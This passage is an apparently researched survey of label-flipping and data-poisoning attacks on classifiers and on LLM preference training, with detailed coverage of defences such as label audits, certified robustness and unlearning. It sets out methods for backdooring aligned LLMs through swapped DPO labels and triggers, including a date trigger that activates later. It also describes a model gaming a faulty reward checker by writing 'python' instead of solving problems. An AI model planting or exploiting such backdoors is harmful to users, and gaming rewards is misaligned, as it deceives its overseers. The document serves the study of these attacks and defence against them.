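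### Plain swaps against swaps with a trigger

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, compared the two kinds of attack. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on 42,537 pairs about harmlessness. In the plain attack, they swapped the answers in some pairs, and in the backdoor attack they also added a trigger to the end of the prompt.

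When the trigger was present, swapping the labels on a random 4% to 5% or so of the dataset made the models harmful. An attacker needed far fewer swaps if they first trained a model on clean labels, then swapped the pairs where that model favoured the chosen answer most strongly. On Llama 2, swapping about 212 pairs selected this way, or 0.5% of the data, led to an average harmfulness rating from GPT-4 of 3.42 out of 5 after five passes over the data. Random swaps needed 4% of the data to reach 3.43. A separate reward model's scores showed the selected swaps to be somewhat less effective than the random ones.

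Without a trigger, the attacker had to swap the labels on about 25% of all pairs, even when selecting them carefully. This did about as much damage as swapping 50% at random, which leaves no information about which answer is safer. Pathmanathan and colleagues call 25% impractical.

The most influential pairs also differ between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, while Llama 2's top pairs included almost none of either model's. An attacker who selected pairs using a different model from the target would probably lose much of the advantage.

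A broader benchmark, *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), covers 22 models but swaps labels only alongside a trigger. One of its attacks rewrites chosen answers to mention a brand or a politician, which is not label flipping. The other swaps 5% of pairs according to one quality, such as helpfulness, and adds the question "What do you think?" to those prompts as a trigger. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, while honesty scores fell by less than 12. Without the trigger, scores usually moved by less than two points. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average fall over four qualities grew from 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 at 32 billion.

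Fu and colleagues also tried the current year as a trigger, putting 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 in the clean ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 when the prompt gave a year from 2020 to 2023, and between 27 and 32 for 2024 to 2027. The trigger therefore also worked for 2026 and 2027, which had not appeared in training. An attacker could wait for the date to activate such a trigger, without changing any later input.

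### How many plain swaps an attack needs

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair adds exactly g to its Bradley-Terry loss, where g is the original chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The loss changes from ln(1 + e^−g) to ln(1 + e^g), so for a gap of 2.2 it goes from 0.1 to 2.3.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this property in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They study DPO for a log-linear model, which represents each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and learns only how much weight to give each one. For such a model, swapping a pair changes the training gradient by

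β × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer)

where β is a setting that controls how far DPO lets the model move from its starting point. The model's current weights do not appear in this expression, so an attacker can work out the effect of every possible swap before training starts. To make training end at a particular target model, the attacker looks for swaps whose effects add up to the opposite of the clean gradient at that target.

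Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, but its size has a simple lower bound. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no single swap can change the gradient by more than 2β. If the clean gradient at the target has length G, an exact attack needs at least G/(2β) swaps. The gradient is a sum over all pairs, so for a fixed target, G usually grows with the dataset, and so does the number of swaps needed. The 250 documents that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' backdoor therefore don't indicate how many plain swaps an attack would need.

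This analysis is exact only for log-linear models. In a full language model, the features change during training, and so does the effect of each swap.

### Losses that tolerate swapped preferences

If a developer knows that a share ε (epsilon) of the labels carry random swaps, they can undo the average effect. A variant of DPO called rDPO does this by replacing the loss on each pair with

[(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the answers swapped] / (1 − 2ε)

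In the example with 20% random swaps, people appear to prefer A 74% of the time. The corrected weight on A is (0.8 × 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.26) / 0.6 = 0.9, which matches the original preference.

This works by moving every observed preference further from 50%. That is the wrong correction for the medicine questions, where the attacker has pushed the cautious answer down to 45%. With ε set to 5%, the corrected figure is 44.4%, so the loss slightly strengthens the reversed preference.

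In tests by Fu and colleagues, rDPO gave little protection against swaps tied to a trigger. On Llama-2-7B, the trigger lowered scores by an average of 30.0 points after ordinary DPO and 28.6 after rDPO. The drop was 22.7 points after IPO, a method that aims for a fixed gap between the answers instead of an ever larger one. Fu and colleagues suspect that IPO overfits less. But poisoning also changed the model's scores on ordinary prompts more with IPO, by 11.6 points compared with 6.5 for DPO.

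A newer defence assumes the attacker chose the swaps deliberately. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, rank pairs by how much a swap would change the gradient and delete the K highest, without trying to identify the swapped pairs. They tested this on 160,000 pairs from Reddit, 48,000 of them swapped, and measured how far the resulting model's choices differed from those of one trained on clean labels.

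Against an attacker who swapped the pairs with the largest effect, deletion reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best possible case for the defence, because swapping a pair doesn't change its rank. The attacker and the developer therefore picked the same 48,000 pairs, and the developer deleted every false label. Against swaps aimed at a particular target model, deletion reduced the divergence by only 9.3%, from 0.1296 to 0.1176, when both versions also had a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

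The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the developer discards good data. Yang and colleagues found that when the attacker swapped fewer labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. Their guarantee covers only log-linear models, and training in the main experiment adjusted just 384 weights.

### False rewards from automatic checkers

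For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human preferences with an automatic checker. The language model writes several answers to a problem, and the checker compares each with an answer key or runs tests on it, then assigns a reward of 1 or 0. A wrong entry in the key or a mistake by the checker acts as a false label. Researchers have mostly studied accidental errors, but an attacker with access to the answer key could cause the same ones.

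Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. Wrong answers then earn a on average, and correct ones earn 1 − b. Training compares answers to the same problem with each other, so what matters is the difference,

J = 1 − a − b

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models false rewards using the share of correct answers marked wrong and the share of wrong answers marked correct. J is 1 minus the sum of these two shares. If both are 20%, J is 0.6, the same as the factor 1 − 2ρ for random label flips, where ρ is the share of labels flipped. The theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative.

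In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 test when trained with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Other researchers, however, call false rewards destructive. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*, attribute most of the disagreement to the kind of error each study used. Random errors mainly slow learning down, while errors the model can learn to exploit may ruin it.

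*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) makes the clearest case that wrong labels damage this kind of training. Earlier work had reported that a model trained on an entirely wrong answer key came within 5% of one trained on a correct key. Zhu and Kang rechecked the wrong key and found that at least 16% of its answers were right, often because the checker had not recognised an equivalent form. After they removed these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored between 8.5 and 10 points below a model trained on correct answers. It scored about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the expected format.

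These false answers were mistakes that the same model had made earlier, so it could easily repeat them and earn the reward. Random flips reward no particular mistake. When Zhu and Kang filled the answer key with random numbers, however, the model performed worse than before training. Their results are also less alarming at realistic error rates, with 10% false answers lowering performance by about 1.5 points.

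Human mistakes can do more damage than that. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

The worst errors in the survey work rather like a trigger that the model supplies itself. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem. It did not learn to do this when the false reward came only half the time. Unlike a backdoor, this failure appears on ordinary questions, since nobody else has to add the trigger.

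The effect of flipped rewards also depends on the model and on how researchers apply the errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming experiment in which flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered the score by less than two points, while flipping those of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

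Some models even improve when rewards are random, which should in theory teach them nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen had already seen the test questions, and reports that random rewards had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama for 3.8%.

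Memorised questions may not be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), rewards assigned by coin toss raised an OLMo-2 model's score on held-out problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Each training prompt was an instruction to solve a maths problem followed by random tokens, so the prompts contained no mathematics for the model to learn. Training must have made an ability it already had easier to use. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers found no consistent gain from random rewards, and sometimes a loss. A rising test score is poor evidence that false rewards are harmless, since the score might have risen without any correct rewards.

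### Flipped labels in the prompt

An attacker can also give a model false labels after training. In the experiments by Nassiri and colleagues described earlier, the models TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL use labelled rows of network traffic, half malicious and half harmless, as context for each query. Someone who can edit those rows can flip their labels without access to the model or its training data.

Relabelling malicious rows as harmless had little effect at the 5% rate mentioned earlier. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 still classified about 99% of clean test rows correctly on both datasets, but TabICL fell to 88% on one and 87% on the other, with large differences between runs. If the 20% is a share of the whole context, as it is for the triggered rows, the attacker had flipped 40% of the malicious class, which is close to the 50% threshold for unmistakable examples.

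By contrast, when the same share of rows carried a trigger, both models classified every triggered malicious query in the first dataset as harmless, while their accuracy on its clean queries stayed above 99.8%. The trigger's position within the row made little difference. Nassiri and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. Filling a fifth of the context with rows that closely resembled the opposite class did not lower accuracy.

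Neither kind of false row changes the model's parameters, so the harm ends when someone removes the rows from the context. The effects of poisoned training data, by contrast, can last long after the developer deletes the data. But if a company stores one set of examples and sends it with every query, the errors will continue until somebody checks that file. A chatbot prompt with a few labelled examples is open to the same attack, though we can't infer from tests on network traffic how closely a language model would follow the false examples.

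## Detecting flipped labels and limiting their damage

### Testing each class separately

A developer who suspects label flipping can start by measuring recall for every class on a test set whose labels the attacker had no chance to change. If recall for trucks has dropped since the previous version of the model, and the model now classifies many trucks as deer, someone may have relabelled trucks as deer in the training data. Careless annotators could cause the same drop, so the next step is to inspect the training labels.

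The test set needs enough examples of each class to distinguish an attack from chance. If the true recall is R and the test set has m examples of the class, chance alone typically moves the measured recall by about √(R(1 − R)/m). In the federated experiment with dogs and cats, dog recall started at about 69%, and an attack with 10% malicious participants lowered it by roughly six points. With 1,000 test dogs, the typical chance variation is 1.5 points, so a six-point fall is easy to notice. With 100 dogs, it is 4.6 points, and the developer could easily attribute the fall to chance. Rare classes are the hardest to test because they have the fewest examples, and they also take the fewest flipped labels to attack.

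The method fails if the attacker also labelled the test set, because a poisoned model can then score better than a correct one. The trusted labels should therefore come from different people. Paudice and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a developer who retrains on data from strangers can still check a small part of it by hand.

Testing by class covers plain flips against a whole class. It misses backdoors and can miss attacks on part of a class.

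### Comparing each label with its neighbours

A label audit looks for examples whose labels don't fit. The method that Paudice and colleagues proposed in 2018 rests on the observation that a harmful flip often hits an example far from the decision boundary, where it ends up surrounded by examples with a different label. For each training example, the procedure is:

1. Find its k nearest neighbours, leaving out the example itself.
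2. Find the most common label among them and the share of neighbours that carry it.
3. If that share reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave it alone.

The developer can repeat the relabelling until no labels change. Paudice and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in three small datasets. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level for the cancer records and the spam, and close to it for the digits. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels where the two classes overlap. A larger k worked better when more labels were flipped. They chose k using a trusted validation set.

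The method fails when the neighbours are poisoned too. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) tests it on film reviews after flipping the labels of the most influential ones. With 40% of the labels flipped, an SVM classified 85.8% of test reviews correctly with no defence, but only 70.6% with relabelling. This is probably because false labels were in the majority in some regions and the procedure spread them to neighbouring reviews.

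### Which features the audit uses

To decide which pictures are nearest to each other, audits usually compare the features that a network computes from each picture, because raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. The network that the developer has just trained learned from the labels under suspicion, which is a problem because it is the obvious one to use.

Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam measured how much this matters in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026). They used FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, to flip the labels of 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Their neighbour check scores how suspicious each picture is by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. They judged the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly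 chosen flipped example scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

For flips meant to turn dogs into cats, the same check on the same labels gave these results:

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same design as the first network, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

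The last row is only a control, because a developer with clean labels doesn't need an audit. It rules out the explanation that a small network trained on labels learns poor features. The features become useless for the audit once the network has fitted the false labels, because fitting them moves the features of the relabelled dogs in among those of the cats.

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious pictures and trained a new network on the rest. They got their best results with a different check, which averages the features of each class and tests whether a picture lies closer to another class's average than to its own. The table compares this check with SPECTRE, an older defence that searches the poisoned network's features for unusual examples.

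| Flips | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck → deer | None | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck → deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| Truck → deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog → cat | None | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog → cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog → cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

Even a network trained on clean labels misclassifies as cats 6.1% of the dog images that contain the trigger, so the success rate of the dog-to-cat attack could never have fallen to zero, but it was still four times that baseline.

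The two pairs gave different results because they differ in how many source-class pictures would look normal to the neighbour check after relabelling. Dey and Islam counted the pictures that already have at least half their neighbours in the target class, and found 265 for dog-to-cat and none for truck-to-deer. A developer with clean labels can make this count before any attack, but it is only a rough guide. Two other pairs, with counts of 72 and 82, kept about as much of the backdoor as dog-to-cat did, and Dey and Islam tested only one of the 29 CIFAR-10 pairs with a count of zero, truck-to-deer.

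### Why a better detection score can mislead

A high AUROC for detecting flipped labels does not guarantee a safe model. On the dog-to-cat flips, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 0.959, and the class-average check scored 0.951. After retraining, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time when Confident Learning had chosen which pictures to delete, and 25.7% of the time when the class-average check had chosen the same number.

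This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while the developer deletes only the top of it. There were 48,500 correct labels and 1,500 false ones. A check that wrongly flags 5% of the correct labels flags 2,425 of them, which is more than all the flips. The cleanup therefore depends on how many flips are in the first few thousand places, where Confident Learning did much worse.

Beyond some point, catching more flips also stopped helping. In one comparison, the first audit caught 45.0% of the flips and the second caught 28.4%, but the attack success rates after retraining were 22.2% and 24.2%, too close to tell apart over three runs. Dey and Islam tested only deleting the suspicious examples. Correcting the labels or giving those examples less weight might work better.

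Both of those audits faced an attacker who knew the class-average check and picked flips that it would not flag. In one test, the class-average check, which had won the earlier comparisons, found only 1.4% of the flips, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour check was also harder to evade. Under the same limit on how suspicious a flip could look, the attacker had 5 usable flips against it and 579 against the class-average check. Hiding from either check weakened the attack. Even with no defence, the hidden attack succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted one. An attacker who redesigned the whole attack around the audit might lose less.

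DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier using its features labels 96.3% of the images correctly, but accuracy may be lower on medical scans or satellite images. Where the audit works, it adds only about 8% to the compute needed to train the network once.

These experiments all concern label-only backdoors. Because the checks look only for a mismatch between picture and label, they should also find plain flips and many ordinary backdoors. A truck with a small patch and the label "deer", for example, still looks like a truck. The checks can't detect a backdoor with correct labels, because there is no mismatch.

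### Training on simulated flips

A developer can train the model to depend less on any small set of labels, rather than search for flips. Early stopping partly achieves this when the flips are scattered. Bal and colleagues designed the FLORAL method for flips that an attacker has deliberately chosen.

FLORAL trains an SVM with curved boundaries. Each training example has a weight, which is zero for examples that don't affect the boundary and large for those that shape it most. In every round, a simulated attacker lists the examples with the largest weights and flips the labels of a random half of them. The model takes one training step on the altered labels, and the next round begins with the new weights. Over many rounds, the model learns a boundary that does not depend on a few influential examples. If the labels were already poisoned, some of the simulated flips turn false labels back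 into true ones. Bal and colleagues found that this happened to 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels.

To use FLORAL with a language model, they trained the SVM on features from the last layer of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The table gives test accuracy on film reviews at the end of training, in per cent.

| Labels flipped | RoBERTa alone | Ordinary SVM on its features | FLORAL on its features |
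|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 90.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| 25% | 86.1 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| 40% | 77.2 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

With 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL is 9.2 points better than RoBERTa alone, but an ordinary SVM provides 8.7 of those points, so the simulated flips add about half a point. They helped more on a toy dataset of 2,000 examples arranged in two interlocking crescents. With 15% of those labels flipped, FLORAL finished at 91.7% accuracy and the ordinary SVM at 82.3%. With 10% flipped, the two were less than a point apart.

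To prepare a model for attack, FLORAL flips the examples that define the boundary, whereas many attacks on SVMs flip examples that the model classifies with confidence. This mismatch could weaken the defence, but Bal and colleagues argue that an SVM resists such outliers fairly well anyway. They also report that FLORAL beat the other defences against alfa, alfa-tilt and Paudice and colleagues' greedy attack, though they acknowledge that its performance may vary against other attacks. They designed FLORAL for plain label flips, not triggers, and it comes with no guarantee.

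### Guarantees for individual predictions

A certificate proves that the model's prediction for one input would stay the same whichever r training labels an attacker had changed. The usual summary is certified accuracy at r flips, the share of test inputs that the model gets right and that have a certificate for at least r flips. This is a severe test because the attacker may choose a different set of r flips for each input.

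The simplest certificate to follow is the partition method that Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced. Suppose a developer divides the training set into 100 parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. For some picture, 70 models answer "truck", 20 answer "deer" and 10 answer something else. Each example belongs to only one part, so a flipped label affects only one model. The worst it can do is to move one vote from "truck" to "deer", which narrows the lead by two. After 24 flips, trucks still lead by at least 46 to 44. After 25, the vote could be tied at 45 each, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number, so the general formula is

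r = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This gives 24 or 25 here. With more than two classes, the developer uses whichever rival gives the smallest r.

The method must divide the examples without looking at the labels. Otherwise a flip could move an example from one part to another and affect two models. Levine and Feizi sort the pictures by their pixel values and deal them out in turn. If the attacker can change only labels, the pictures themselves are trustworthy, and all the models can share features that a network has learned from the whole set of unlabelled pictures. This makes a large difference on CIFAR-10:

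| What the attacker may change | Models | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Certified for half of all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 50 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 25 flips |
| Labels only | 250 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 124 flips |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 392 flips |
| Anything | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 insertions or deletions |
| Anything | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 insertions or deletions |

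More models allow larger certificates, because r can never exceed half the number of models. But each model then learns from fewer labels, only 50 in the version with 1,000 models.

The certificate still applies if the labels were already poisoned when it was computed. If at most r of them differ from the true labels, a vote trained on the true labels would have given the same answer. The certificate does not show that this answer is right or that the attacker flipped at most r labels.

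This kind of certificate also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the trigger must not already fool a model trained on clean data. The developer computes the vote for the picture with the trigger in it, and the guarantee applies to that vote. The "labels only" rows apply to label-only backdoors. An ordinary backdoor also alters pictures, and each altered picture counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered pictures, while a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 needs about 75.

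### Smoothing over the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, had published the first certificate of this type for label flips a few months earlier. Imagine training a model over and over, each time after flipping every label at random with a small probability q, and then taking the most common answer. If almost all the runs agree although their labels differ, a few deliberate flips cannot change the result either. With two classes, if a share p of the runs give the winning answer, it is safe against r flips as long as

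r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)]

For q = 0.0001 and r = 23, the formula requires that fewer than one run in 10¹⁸⁴ gives the other answer, which nobody could establish by training models. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore restrict the method to a linear classifier on fixed features, whose answer is a weighted sum of the training labels. A standard inequality for such sums then puts an upper limit on the probability of the other answer without sampling.

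One test used 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish. An attacker could change an undefended model's answer for over 99% of test pictures with at most 23 flips each. The smoothed model gave correct answers certified against 23 flips for 81.3% of test pictures. On CIFAR-10, half the test pictures had correct answers certified against up to 175 flips, less than half as many flips as the partition method reached. Smoothing also reduces accuracy somewhat. When telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the smoothed model was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one.

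Results on the same two digits show how much the difficulty of the task matters. Levine and Feizi used a specialised version of the partition method to certify 95.5% of the test pictures against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the training labels. Paudice and colleagues' attack had increased the error on this task sixfold by flipping 20% of the labels. Presumably a network can sort 1s from 7s almost perfectly before it sees any labels, so the labels only have to settle which group is which, and a bare majority of correct labels is enough for that.

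Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, turn this idea into a general limit. If the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify some input correctly, they conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. For 50,000 examples and n = 50, that is roughly 1,000. They proved it for several simplified tasks, such as classes that form round clouds of points, assuming an attacker who can insert and remove examples as well as relabel them. If the conjecture is true beyond these tasks, the partition method is already within a constant factor of the best possible, and the way to improve it is to find models that learn from fewer examples. Better use of cropped and altered copies of the training pictures doubled the method's certificates on CIFAR-10 without lowering accuracy.

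### Exact certificates

Both methods give a lower limit on the number of flips a prediction can withstand. The true number may be much higher, and an exact certificate provides it.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, obtained the first exact certificate against label flipping for neural networks. They used the known result that, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it with a certain loss gives the same answers as training an SVM with a particular measure of similarity. The conditions that an SVM's solution must satisfy can be written as constraints, so checking whether any r flips can change a prediction becomes a single optimisation problem over the labels and the SVM's weights, instead of one problem nested inside another. For a network of finite width, the answer holds only with high probability,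 and only if the network is wide enough.

They applied this to graph networks, which classify items using the links between them. One test used research papers linked by citations, in two classes with ten labelled papers each, so a single flip changed 5% of the labels. With the best design they tried, 79.1% of predictions were correct and safe against any one flip, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the citations. No prediction was safe against four flips under any design, but this assumes the attacker can pick a different four for each paper. An attacker who poisons a dataset once has to use the same four against every paper, and in that case more than 40% of predictions stayed the same for the main designs.

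Exact certification does not change the model, so it does not reduce accuracy. However, the problem is NP-hard, and the computation is practical for at most a few hundred labels.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) made the exact calculation faster in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They found conditions under which it takes only polynomial time for infinitely wide networks, which makes CIFAR-10 feasible. They then combined it with the partition method's voting, which assumes that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote. If every model in the earlier example needs at least three flips, an attacker who has to change 25 votes needs at least 75 flips, and the certificate rises from 24 to 74. On CIFAR-10, ten models with this extra information certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test picture than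 1,000 models without it. Training a thousand models may therefore be unnecessary, although the exact calculation applies to idealised networks and the looser calculations for ordinary ones give weaker results.

Partitioning also requires many labels. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on a citation graph with seven classes. Dividing the labels among 80 models reduced accuracy to about 40%, compared with 79% for one model trained on all of them. With 281 models, each had four labels on average, fewer than the number of classes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore have each model extend its own labels, first by passing them along citations to neighbouring papers and then by adding its most confident predictions. Each model still depends only on its own share of the original labels, so one flipped label still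 affects only one vote.

### Signed records

None of these methods checks where a label came from, so a developer can also keep a signed record for each label. The annotator's software computes a short fingerprint of the picture and its label together, and signs it with a private key that only that annotator holds. If someone later changes "truck" to "deer" in the label file, the signature no longer matches. The developer should also sign the complete list of records, or an intruder could delete examples unnoticed.

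This stops the insider who edits the data directly, and it works equally well against label flips and backdoors added after signing. It doesn't stop a dishonest annotator, whose signature on a false label is valid, or a malicious teacher model that supplies wrong labels.

Signatures help developers deal with dishonest annotators afterwards, because they tie each label to an account. A developer can mix pictures with known answers into everyone's work. An annotator who flips one label in ten at random has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of getting at least one of 30 such pictures wrong. Honest people make mistakes too, so a single error proves little. But an account that marks an unusual number of trucks as deer is worth investigating, and the developer can then find every other label it supplied. However, an annotator who flips labels on only one rare kind of picture would probably pass this check.

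### Removing the poison after training

If a developer finds all the false labels, the most reliable fix is to correct or delete them and retrain the model from scratch. But retraining a large model is expensive, and developers rarely find every false label in an audit.

The harm that missed examples can still do depends on the attack. Suppose an attacker has relabelled 3,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 trucks as deer, and the developer finds half of the flips. Deleting those leaves 1,500 false labels against 2,000 true ones, or 43% false, which is below the 50% threshold for unmistakable pictures. Correcting them lowers the share to 30%. Finding half the flips may therefore be enough for the model to learn the class correctly. In a backdoor attack, no correctly labelled pictures counteract the poisoned ones that remain. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, stress that retraining fails when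 some of the poison is still in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model without full retraining. One such method, SSD, weakens the parameters that matter most for the examples to be forgotten. Schoepf and Foster adapted it for backdoor attacks in which only some of the poisoned examples are known. Their version removed triggers more effectively than SSD and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

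Results like this may not carry over to other settings. *MUBox* (2025) ran the same tests on 20 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, using ordinary training pictures instead of poison. In one test, the methods had to forget 1,000 pictures drawn from all the classes. SSD lowered test accuracy from 93.2% to 50.1%. Several other methods preserved accuracy but hardly forgot anything. Their networks still gave the original label for all 1,000 pictures, compared with 90.1% for a network retrained without those pictures. Most methods did much better when they had to forget a whole class, the test that unlearning papers use most often.

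The developer can also prepare for removal by training separate models on separate parts of the data, much as in the partition method. Then only the models trained on the bad examples need retraining. In *MUBox*, this saved almost no time, since 1,000 scattered pictures are bound to fall in all five parts. Dividing the data had also already lowered accuracy by nearly ten points. The method would save more time if the false labels all came from one annotator and the developer had kept each annotator's work in a single part. That arrangement would also limit a dishonest annotator to one vote, however many labels they flipped.
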